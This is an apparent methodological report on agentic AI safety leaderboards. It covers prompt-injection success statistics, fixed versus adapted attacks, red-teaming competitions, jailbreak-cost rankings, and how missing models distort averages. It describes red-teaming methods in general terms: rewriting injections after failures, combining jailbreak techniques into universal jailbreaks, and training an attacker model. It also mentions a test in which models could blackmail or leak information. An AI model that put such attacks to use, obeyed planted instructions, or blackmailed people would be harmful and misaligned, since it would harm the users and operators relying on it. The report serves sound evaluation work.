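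Attempts by human attackers are dependent in other ways, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works. In the late 2025 competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for tool-using agents, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is that narrow only if the roughly 90,000 attempts are counted as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger.

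Changing the attack between attempts also helps the attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates a 99.6% chance of success within ten attempts, but 93.6% if the attacker only resends the same prompt.

To measure success within k attempts, a builder can run more than k attempts on each case and work out how often a random k of them would include a success. With m attempts and s successes, the estimate for one case is:

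1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 5 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 42%. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study in which one agent attacks another, uses this method with 100 attempts on each of 41 tasks and averages the estimates over the tasks. The same 100 attempts give an estimate for every k up to 100. The method works only if the order of attempts doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

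### What zero successes can show

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3/n. Zero successes in 50 cases are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. If many of the cases are variants of one another, n should be closer to the number of separate scenarios.

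The bound matters most when models are tested on different numbers of cases. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained a small language model to write attacks. They report using all 949 AgentDojo cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, but only the 144 banking cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, citing the cost of API access. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six standard attacks, followed by the rate for the trained attacker.

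| Model | Lowest standard attack | Highest standard attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53% | 23.60% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.97% | 20.48% | 47.97% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.11% | 1.60% | 11.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00% | 5.69% | 12.59% |

The standard attacks on Claude seem to have covered the full benchmark of 949 cases, with only the trained attacker limited to the 144 banking cases. Claude's 5.69%, for instance, is 54 out of 949, while the nearest possible result from a single pass over 144 cases is 5.56%. Claude's other scores for the standard attacks also match whole numbers out of 949. With 949 cases, Claude's 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. With 144, that bound would be 2.1%, far above the 0.11% for GPT-5 nano. If the standard attacks did cover the full benchmark, Claude's 5.69% and 12.59% come from different sets of tasks,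 and the gap between them may partly reflect how vulnerable the agent is in the banking environment. Publishing the number of successes and cases next to every percentage would settle the question.

The smaller sample also makes the trained attacker's score on Claude less certain. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that score is about 7% to 18%, so the ranking of Claude and GPT-5 nano under this attack is unknown. An additional filter from the company hosting Claude may also have lowered the attacker's score.

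Cost was a problem because the trained attacker could use up to 260 evaluations per case, compared with one for a standard attack. At 15 cents per evaluation, the cost of a 10-step GPT-5 rollout in the earlier example, a full search would cost $39 per case, or $5,600 for 144 cases and $37,000 for 949. At Claude Opus 4.1's prices, 949 cases would cost up to $417,000. These are upper limits because the search stops when it succeeds, which also makes the most resistant models the most expensive to test.

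*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found few measures other than attack success rate that were comparable across benchmarks. When a study reports a success rate without the number of attempts, readers can miss a 260-fold difference in effort.

### Fixed or adapted attacks

Fixed attacks use the same text for every model, so the leaderboard's builder can compare models case by case and anyone with the text can repeat the test. In an adapted attack, a person or program revises the text after seeing how a particular model responds. The type of attack can change both the models' scores and their ranking.

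In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. They first tried the original instruction from each page. If it failed, language models studied the agent's behaviour and rewrote the instruction, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the results, along with the highest expected success rate from repeating the original instruction 64 times, assuming the attempts are independent.

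| Agent | Original, one attempt | Original, 64 attempts (upper limit) | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

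Kimi K2 shares second place under the original attacks and comes last under the adapted ones. Claude Sonnet 5 moves from fourth to first. The adapted scores reflect both rewritten attacks and more attempts. For GPT-5.5, Haiku and Kimi, the adapted rate is far higher than repeating the original attack could produce, so the rewriting must have helped. For Sonnet and Flash-Lite, extra attempts alone could account for the increase. A builder can separate the two effects by repeating the original attack 64 times on a sample of tasks.

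Adapted attacks need many rollouts per task but can need far fewer tasks. If the rates in the table are accurate, telling Sonnet 5 from GPT-5.5 takes about 30 tasks with adapted attacks, or at most 1,920 rollouts per model plus the cost of rewriting the attacks, and the result favours Sonnet. With the original attacks, it takes about 800 tasks and the result favours GPT-5.5. Testing with the original attacks would cost less and give a precise result, but that result would be less useful because a determined attacker will not stop after one failure.

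The type of goal also affects how clearly adapted attacks separate the agents. When the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and on at least 86% against five of the other six agents. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file, the rates ranged from 7.90% for Sonnet 5 to 91.41% for Kimi. Goals of the second kind are closer to the harm an agentic leaderboard is supposed to measure, which is a good reason to favour them.

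Fixed attacks become outdated because developers train new models to resist them. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack on AgentDojo's workspace tasks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks and keeping the others for the final test. The best new attack succeeded on 81% of the held-out tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. This approach costs less than searching on every case because the builder runs one search per model and then one rollout per case.

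A fixed set of attacks can also favour some models, depending on which models the attacks originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on every model. Of these, 344 had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A set with more attacks from resistant models would therefore produce higher success rates on all models. In the competition, attacks succeeded most often on Gemini, at 8.5%, but the selected attacks succeeded less often on Gemini (45%) than on Qwen (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%).

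Attacks also often failed when rerun on the model they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues judged each competition attack only once and recommend several runs for a more stable result. A builder who keeps only the successful attacks will always include some that succeeded by luck, so the first score will be too high for a model that many of the attacks were written for.

Scores from adapted attacks are also hard to compare, because nobody can guarantee that two models faced equally good attackers. A program that rewrites attacks may happen to suit one family of models. In competitions, participants choose which models to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts while Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition late, and the organizers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, perhaps because participants had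 become more skilled by then. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it, which makes large differences between models more credible.

Competitions also cost money that a leaderboard builder may not have. The spring 2025 event offered $171,800 in prizes for about 1.8 million attempts, and its successor later that year offered $40,000 for about 272,000. That is 10 to 15 cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running the agents. Such a competition also has to be repeated to stay current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports this approach because real attackers keep changing their methods.

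A builder with a limited budget can run fixed attacks on every case, then an adapted search on a random sample, with the same limit on attempts for every model. With 100 cases and up to 64 attempts per case, the search takes at most 6,400 rollouts per model, or $960 at 15 cents each, plus the cost of the attacking model. The search score has a standard error of up to five points, which is enough to detect reversals as large as the one between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The two scores should stay in separate columns, because an average of 2% and 31% wouldn't show how a model performs against either attacker. The fixed set will need new attacks once most models score near zero on it.

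### Ranking models by what an attacker must spend

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that uses the attacker's cost as the score. It tests chat models, not agents. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain that they sent prompts directly to each model, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave it no agent scaffold. The results are therefore not direct evidence about tool use, but an agentic leaderboard could use a similar score.

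Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks by combining 67 publicly known or in-house techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Running all 1,500 jailbreaks on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million tests, which they call "prohibitively expensive". Instead, they screened each jailbreak on a few requests and ran only those that passed on the full set.

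| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a lower bound, for the same reason that zero successes give an upper bound on a success rate. By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks out of 100 million. The automated judge may also have overlooked some, since it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. The launch post warns that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified as secure.

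Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate because it includes the number of attempts, but it also depends on prices. In the random search, Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini, while Gemini cost 4.8 times as much to break, so the success rate alone does not determine the dollar score. A leaderboard should also publish the number of attempts, so that readers do not mistake a price change for a change in safety. A dollar score is harder to define for prompt injection, because the victim pays for the agent's work and the attacker pays mainly for practising beforehand.

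The expert's jailbreaks worked far more often than the random ones, but both sets ranked the models in the same order. For Grok and Gemini, success rates by area were also similar across the two methods (rank correlation 0.93). When models differ this much, cheap fixed attacks can be enough to rank them. They cannot rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither model failed.

Timm and colleagues left out adapted attacks because searching against a live model is too expensive across so many jailbreaks and requests, but they note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most resistant models. A leaderboard builder could run adapted attacks only on the models that fixed attacks fail to separate. For two models, with 100 requests per model and 64 attempts per request, that would take at most 12,800 tests, less than 1% of the full grid.

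## Choosing models and handling the gaps

Every model on a leaderboard must be run repeatedly under each attack setting, so adding a model raises the cost, just as adding an attack does. If one run of one model under one attack setting costs $50, a builder with $20,000 can afford 400 runs and has to decide how to divide them among models, attack settings and repeats.

### Three ways to spend $20,000

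Each design in the table uses all 400 runs. The table gives the smallest difference between two models, in percentage points, that each design would detect 80% of the time. These figures assume that a run covers 200 tasks and that each model has a run-to-run variance of W = 0.09, as in the earlier examples. They apply only to these exact tasks.

| Models | Attack settings | Runs per cell | Runs per model | Detectable under one attack | Detectable in the average over all attacks |
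|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With 40 models, most readers will find the one they are asking about, and ten attacks give a fair chance of including one that works on each model. But each model-attack pair is run only once, so the builder can't directly measure how much scores vary between runs. The average over all ten attacks is fairly steady because it uses ten runs per model, but it is the wrong score for anyone worried about an attacker who picks the best attack. If all ten attacks worked equally well, the highest of ten single-run scores would be about three points too high by chance. With five attacks and ten runs each, the error would be less than one point.

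The eight-model design gives the most precise scores, which suits a company choosing from a shortlist. But most of that precision applies only to these exact tasks. For other similar tasks, assuming the same spread between tasks as before, the smallest detectable difference under one attack is 10.9 points with one run, 7.8 with five and 7.4 with ten. Eight models are also too few to show whether safety correlates with other traits, such as capability.

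For a public ranking, 20 models with four attacks and five runs is probably the best default. It can include the main models of most large developers, measures the variation in every cell, and is only slightly less precise than a design with ten runs. Its weakness is that four attacks may not include the one that a particular model is vulnerable to.

Some models cost more to run than others, and the expensive ones become harder to include as a builder repeats each run more often. A model that costs $500 per run would cost $5,000 in the 40-model design, $10,000 in the 20-model design and $25,000 in the eight-model design, which is more than the entire budget.

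### How gaps arise

When Kapoor and Stroebl built HAL, they estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on the whole sweep. So they ran Claude Sonnet 4 there instead. The estimate probably covers several runs, since HAL uses two scaffolds on that benchmark and tests Opus 4.1 at two levels of reasoning effort.

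Readers can easily mistake such a gap for a poor result. The home page of Princeton University's *HAL* shows the top three agents on each of nine benchmarks. Opus 4.1 appears on five of these lists, but it is missing from the one for Online Mind2Web because nobody ran it on that benchmark.

Earlier results could not fill many of HAL's gaps. Kapoor and Stroebl looked for previous tests of their models on the nine benchmarks and found none for AssistantBench, a set of web-assistance tasks. Most earlier SciCode results came from models that answered without tools. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

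A missing scaffold can matter as much as a missing model. On CORE-Bench Hard, HAL's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the team's own CORE-Agent. It scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold, or 95.5% after the team corrected some scores by hand. Opus 4.1 is two places below it with 51.1%, but it used CORE-Agent, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model.

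New models create further gaps, and HAL has stopped filling them. On 16 November 2026, its home page still had a notice that the team had paused adding new models so that it could measure reliability. The rollout count was 26,597, the same as in April. The newest model in its top-three lists was Claude Opus 4.5, although F5's chat ranking had included the newer Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 by August.

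The notice does not mention cost. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs, written by members of the EvalEval Coalition, interprets the pause as partly due to cost. It argues that published scores are still too noisy and that reducing the noise is expensive. This is plausible, but it is not the HAL team's stated reason.

The reliability research itself illustrates the trade-off between coverage and repetition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks, according to *New Paper*, a blog post about the research. The original sweep covered nine models on nine benchmarks.

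The resulting dashboard's safety column can't replace an attack benchmark. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, all 15 agents have a safety score of 0.99 or 1.00. Scores vary more on Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where 11 airline customer-service agents score between 0.87 and 1.00. These scores measure how often an agent produces harmful content or breaks a policy, and a high score does not show that the agent would resist a planted instruction.

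### Which models go missing

Missing models are rarely a random sample. Some are left out because they are expensive, as Opus 4.1 was. New ones are missing because benchmarks are slow to run, which Kapoor and Stroebl say is one reason leaderboards fall behind. Outside testers can't run models that a developer keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers. Models from less well-known companies are easy to overlook, and all nine of HAL's original models came from four developers.

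A model's safety can also affect the cost of testing it. Resistant models cost the most in a search with adapted attacks, so a builder who drops the most expensive models from such a test would tend to lose safe ones. In a test of harmful user requests, the builder would tend to lose unsafe models, because compliant models cost the most there.

Some models can't complete a test at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge, which asks a model to label saved agent transcripts as safe or unsafe, produced scores for 21 models. InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the results of its tools, produced scores for all 22. AgentDojo tests for the same behavior, but it and AgentHarm require a model to support tool calls directly. AgentHarm produced scores for 19 models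 and AgentDojo for five.

Wang and colleagues also found that less capable models produced more output that InjecAgent's scorer could not use. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and had a rank correlation of 0.55 with general knowledge. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.) If a builder ignores invalid outputs, the scores of weaker models will be based on fewer cases.

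### Coverage of public pages in 2026

Three public pages show how much coverage varies. "Not shown" means that the results table has no such information.

| Page | Models | Scaffolds | Attack settings | Runs | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5's agentic ranking | Top 10 only | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | 6 August 2026 |
| Stanford AIMS Lab's AgentDojo page | 22 | Not shown | Not shown | One result per model and item | No date; newest model is from February 2025 |
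| HAL's AgentHarm page | 6 | Not shown | Not shown | 1 | No date; newest model is from December 2024 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page has 29 rows but only 22 models, because testers combined four of the models with different defences. The models come from five companies, and none is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The page ranks the rows by average score, but 26% of the cells are empty, so two averages may cover different items. The lab's *OS-Harm* page, for a safety benchmark of computer-use agents, has 512 items but only seven entries.

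F5 updates its rankings roughly every month, but gaps in them are hard to interpret. F5 Labs (2026) cautions that models may appear and disappear in its chart because the chart shows only each month's top ten. However, low scores don't explain every absence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the May 2026 top ten, even though F5's notes for that month list its chat score as 98.15, which would have put it second.

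The agentic ranking has similar unexplained gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 led it in July with 98.26 and was missing in August, when the tenth-placed model scored 83.09. Either Sonnet 5 lost more than 15 points in a month or F5 left it out for another reason. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were on the August chat list but not the agentic one. Readers can't tell whether these models did badly as agents or F5 never tested them in that role.

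F5 also appears to reuse old agentic scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 94.57 in every monthly agentic ranking from November 2025 to June 2026, while its chat score kept changing. Reusing a score saves money and avoids a gap, but is only valid if the test stays the same. In August, Haiku scored 90.61. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to the ranking that month with 88.71, down from 98.05 in March. These drops suggest that F5 had changed the test. With its March score, Opus 4.5 would have ranked first in August instead of third.

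### How a gap distorts an average

This invented example gives attack success rates, where lower is safer, for three models on three benchmarks. Nobody has run model B on the hardest benchmark.

| Model | Office tasks | Web tasks | Coding tasks | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 25% | Not run | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% |

B has the best average even though A is safer on both benchmarks that they share. If B were run on the coding tasks and attacks succeeded 65% of the time, its average would rise to 35% and it would fall to second place. It would stay first only if that rate were below 50%. Skipping the strongest attack setting can also make a model rank too high, even if it has run every benchmark.

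### Using a common panel

The builder can rank only models that have a score in every column. This common panel makes averages comparable, but it discards results already paid for. In the example, the builder could drop B, or keep all three models and drop the coding tasks. Removing those tasks puts A ahead of B again, but the ranking then excludes the hardest test.

The benchmark with the fewest models limits the size of the panel. Wang and colleagues had 18 models with valid scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Adding AgentDojo would have reduced that number to at most five. A later, wider version of their grid had 46 models and nine kinds of test, including knowledge tests. They filled 262 of its 414 cells, or 63%.

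Changing the panel can also change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with a test of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. They asked whether models that correctly recognised harmless transcripts on R-Judge also avoided blackmail and leaks. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 on the common panel of 18 models and +0.23 on 25 models.

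Most of the fall in the correlation came from new models. Including two of the original models that the common panel had left out lowered it only from +0.41 to +0.37, and adding the five new ones lowered it to +0.23. Both figures are imprecise, and with 18 models the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the relationship is weaker than it first seemed, but it is enough reason for a builder not to present +0.41 as a general fact about models.

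Smaller panels can be much more misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An eight-model leaderboard is exposed to the same risk, and ten runs per cell would not reduce it, because the risk comes from which models are included.

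### Leaving cells blank

The builder can instead publish every score, leave the missing cells blank and give no total. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four safety benchmarks and chose not to merge the results into one leaderboard. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they don't agree at all, and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so there was no sign of a common order that a total could summarise.

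Wang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement on their common panel. The table shows four of the panel's 18 models, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless transcripts that the model labelled as harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
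| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on this R-Judge measure. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. Llama's total score on a leaderboard would depend almost entirely on which benchmarks the builder included.

Even within one benchmark, the choice of score can change how models rank. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe transcripts that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Llama's results give an F1 of about 0.70, almost the same as o3-mini's 0.702, although Llama labels nearly every harmless transcript as unsafe.

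Leaving blanks in the table is honest, but readers will still want to know which of two models is safer. The builder can let them pick two models and compare only the benchmarks where both have scores. In the invented example, A would be five points ahead of B on each shared benchmark. The builder should also state the reason for each blank, such as cost, no access, a failed run or a release date after the last update.

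### Estimating missing scores

Statistical imputation fills a blank with an estimate based on the other scores. A simple method assumes that the difference in vulnerability between benchmarks is the same for every model. In the invented example, A and C score 45 points worse on coding than on the average of the other two benchmarks. B's average on those two is 20%, so its estimated coding score is 65%. Its overall average becomes 35%, and the order is A, B, C.

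The calculation assumes that B differs from A and C on coding by as much as it does elsewhere. It also assumes that the reason B's score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been. If B's developer trained it specifically to resist attacks in code, the true figure might be 40%, and B would be the safest of the three. If the builder skipped B because long, successful attacks made testing it too expensive, the true figure might be 80%.

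A model's scores on other benchmarks may also be poor predictors of its missing score. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r, predicting one from the other gives a typical error about √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which would reduce the error by only about 6%. The strongest correlation they found, after adjusting for general knowledge, was +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which would reduce the error by about 30%. That correlation is high partly because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

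Imputed scores need an error range and a clear label. One method is to fill each gap many times with values drawn from the plausible range, recalculate the ranking each time, and report how often each model takes each place. This shows the uncertainty under the chosen statistical model, but not whether its assumptions are wrong.

### Bounding the missing scores

A safer check is to calculate the ranking with the best and worst possible values for the missing results. B's average would be 13.3% if every coding attack failed and 46.7% if every one succeeded. The available results therefore aren't enough to rank B, which could take any of the three places.

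Wang and colleagues did this for the invalid outputs on InjecAgent. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted among valid outputs only, then with every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and then with every invalid output counted as safe.

| Model | Valid outputs, out of 300 | Valid only | Invalid counted as attack success | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
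| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |

Among valid outputs, Gemini is 39 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. If the builder counts invalid outputs as safe, Llama moves ahead because most of Llama's outputs were invalid. GPT-4.1-nano is safer than o3-mini on valid outputs but falls behind it if every invalid output counts as a successful attack. The true answer may lie between these extremes, but a ranking that reverses between them depends on a scoring rule that few readers will notice.

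Bounds can also support a conclusion when scores are missing. Wang and colleagues found the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test without AgentHarm scores for two models. They then tried every combination of possible scores for the two, in steps of 0.01, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. It was therefore positive for every combination, though for some the uncertainty interval included zero.

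### Keeping the list current

The builder should decide which models to include before seeing any results, using a rule such as the two most widely used models from each of ten developers. Otherwise the builder may be tempted to add models until an interesting pattern appears or to drop one whose score looks odd. For the final expansion of their panel, Wang and colleagues fixed a list of 17 candidates in advance and decided eligibility from technical records, such as whether a run had finished, without looking at safety scores. But they had already seen the results from earlier stages, so they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

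It also makes sense to hold back money for models that don't exist yet. In the 20-model design, each model costs $1,000. A builder could test 16 at launch and keep $4,000, enough to test three new models later and rerun one of the original models alongside them. If the original model's score has changed by more than its run-to-run variation can explain, the test or the model has probably changed, and the new scores should not be listed in the same column as the old ones.

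## Cutting the cost without changing the ranking

In the 20-model design described above, each new model costs $1,000 to test. If a cheaper procedure ranks the models in the same order, the builder can spend the savings on more models or stronger attacks. Researchers have measured most of these savings on capability benchmarks, where missing an unusual failure does little harm. Safety tests are often meant to find unusual failures, so a method that preserves a capability ranking may not preserve a safety ranking.

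### Running fewer tasks

Benchmarks that score single replies can be made much smaller. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM, Stanford University's large collection of language-model tests, in which using 100 to 200 times less computing kept nearly the same order of models. tinyBenchmarks replaced the 14,000 questions of the knowledge test MMLU with 100 and estimated full scores with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction Hugging Face reports is 2 to 3.5 times. These benchmarks are small to begin with (a 100-fold cut would leave AgentHarm with one of its 110 base tasks), and each rollout is long and noisy.

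The figure for agents comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which tested a simple filter that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. In item response theory, a statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent passes. The product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and only 0.02 when p is 2%.

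Ndzomga used published results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven HAL benchmarks, all of which measure capability. The basic test hides one agent, uses the other agents' results to choose tasks, and checks whether the hidden agent's score on those tasks ranks it correctly. Harder versions hide every agent that uses a particular scaffold, hide a random fifth of the agents, or add agents in the order they joined the leaderboard. The table shows the average rank correlation with the full benchmark across all these tests, and compares the filter with 100 random selections of the same size.

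| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Filter | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
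| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

The cut is between 44% and 70%, or 1.8 to 3.3 times, on every benchmark except SciCode, where the filter fails because almost every task is too hard. This is slightly less than Hugging Face's range. On the seven benchmarks where the filter works, it mainly helps by avoiding an unlucky random selection of tasks. On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, an average random selection does about as well as the filter.

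These correlations are probably somewhat too high. Each agent's short score comes from the same rollouts as its full score, so a lucky rollout can raise both. If a builder ran only the selected tasks, the short score would come from new rollouts, and the order would match the full benchmark less closely. Even with a good correlation, closely ranked agents can end up in the wrong order. In the test with hidden scaffolds, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs in the right order. A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 pairs, so at that rate about 19 would be reversed.

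The filter also requires full results from some agents before it can be applied. Ndzomga recommends first running 5 to 10 agents on every task, and closer to 15 for a stable selection. If a builder runs the first 10 of 20 models on all 200 tasks and the other 10 on 84, the total falls from 4,000 rollouts to 2,840, a saving of 29% even though the filter removed 58% of the tasks. The saving grows as more models arrive, but a large jump in model ability can make the old selection useless.

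### Why a difficulty filter can hide rare failures

In a safety test, a case that only one model in 20 fails has a pass rate of 95%, so the filter removes it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attack cases, of which 25 each work against 30% to 70% of earlier models and the other 75 almost never work. Model X fails 8 of the 25 and none of the 75. Model Y fails the same 8 and 6 of the 75. Their attack success rates are 8% and 14% on the full benchmark, but both are 32% on the filtered version because the filter removed the 6 cases on which they differ.

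It has also quadrupled X's apparent attack success rate. Ndzomga found that reduced benchmarks predict rankings much better than scores, and advises operators to publish either rankings alone or predicted full scores with an error range. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know the attack success rate, because even the safest model on the list may be too dangerous.

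On some safety benchmarks, keeping only tasks in the 30% to 70% band would leave very few to run. In the BrowseSafe++ results discussed earlier, the original attacks worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent, for a total of about 139 successes across all seven agents. A task falls in the band only if three or four of the seven agents fail it, so at most 46 tasks, or 4.5%, could qualify. Ndzomga suggests widening the band to as much as 15% to 85% when it contains fewer than 10% of the tasks, but even then at most 69 tasks could qualify.

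A safer version keeps the 25 informative cases and adds a random third of the others, counting each of those results three times. The builder runs 50 cases, and the estimate of the full score is correct on average. Its standard error for model Y is about 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 for a plain random half of the benchmark. The filter therefore gains very little when many of a model's failures are rare. A random sample that takes the same share of cases from each kind of harm is simpler, and it lets the builder publish an attack success rate as well as a ranking.

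### Testing in stages

Cutting tasks treats every model alike, but most of the uncertainty in a ranking lies between models with similar scores. Hugging Face describes Flash-HELM, a procedure that runs a cheap version of the benchmark on every model and spends the expensive runs only on the leading candidates. In the 20-model design, with four attack settings and $50 per run, it could work like this:

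| Stage | Models | Attack settings | New runs per cell | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every model | 20 | 4 | 1 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Repeat the leading models | 6 | 4 | 4 | 96 | $4,800 |

The total is $8,800 instead of $20,000, and the six leading models still get five runs per cell. The other 14 get one run each, so the leaderboard should show the number of runs beside every score and not rank those 14 precisely.

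The builder uses noisy first-stage scores to decide which models to test again. With 200 tasks and the run-to-run variance assumed earlier, one run under one attack has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A model that is truly three points safer than the cut-off would miss it about 8% of the time, and one six points safer about 0.2% of the time. The builder should therefore also retest models that miss the cut-off by a few points. Averaging over four attacks halves the standard deviation, so a smaller margin is then enough.

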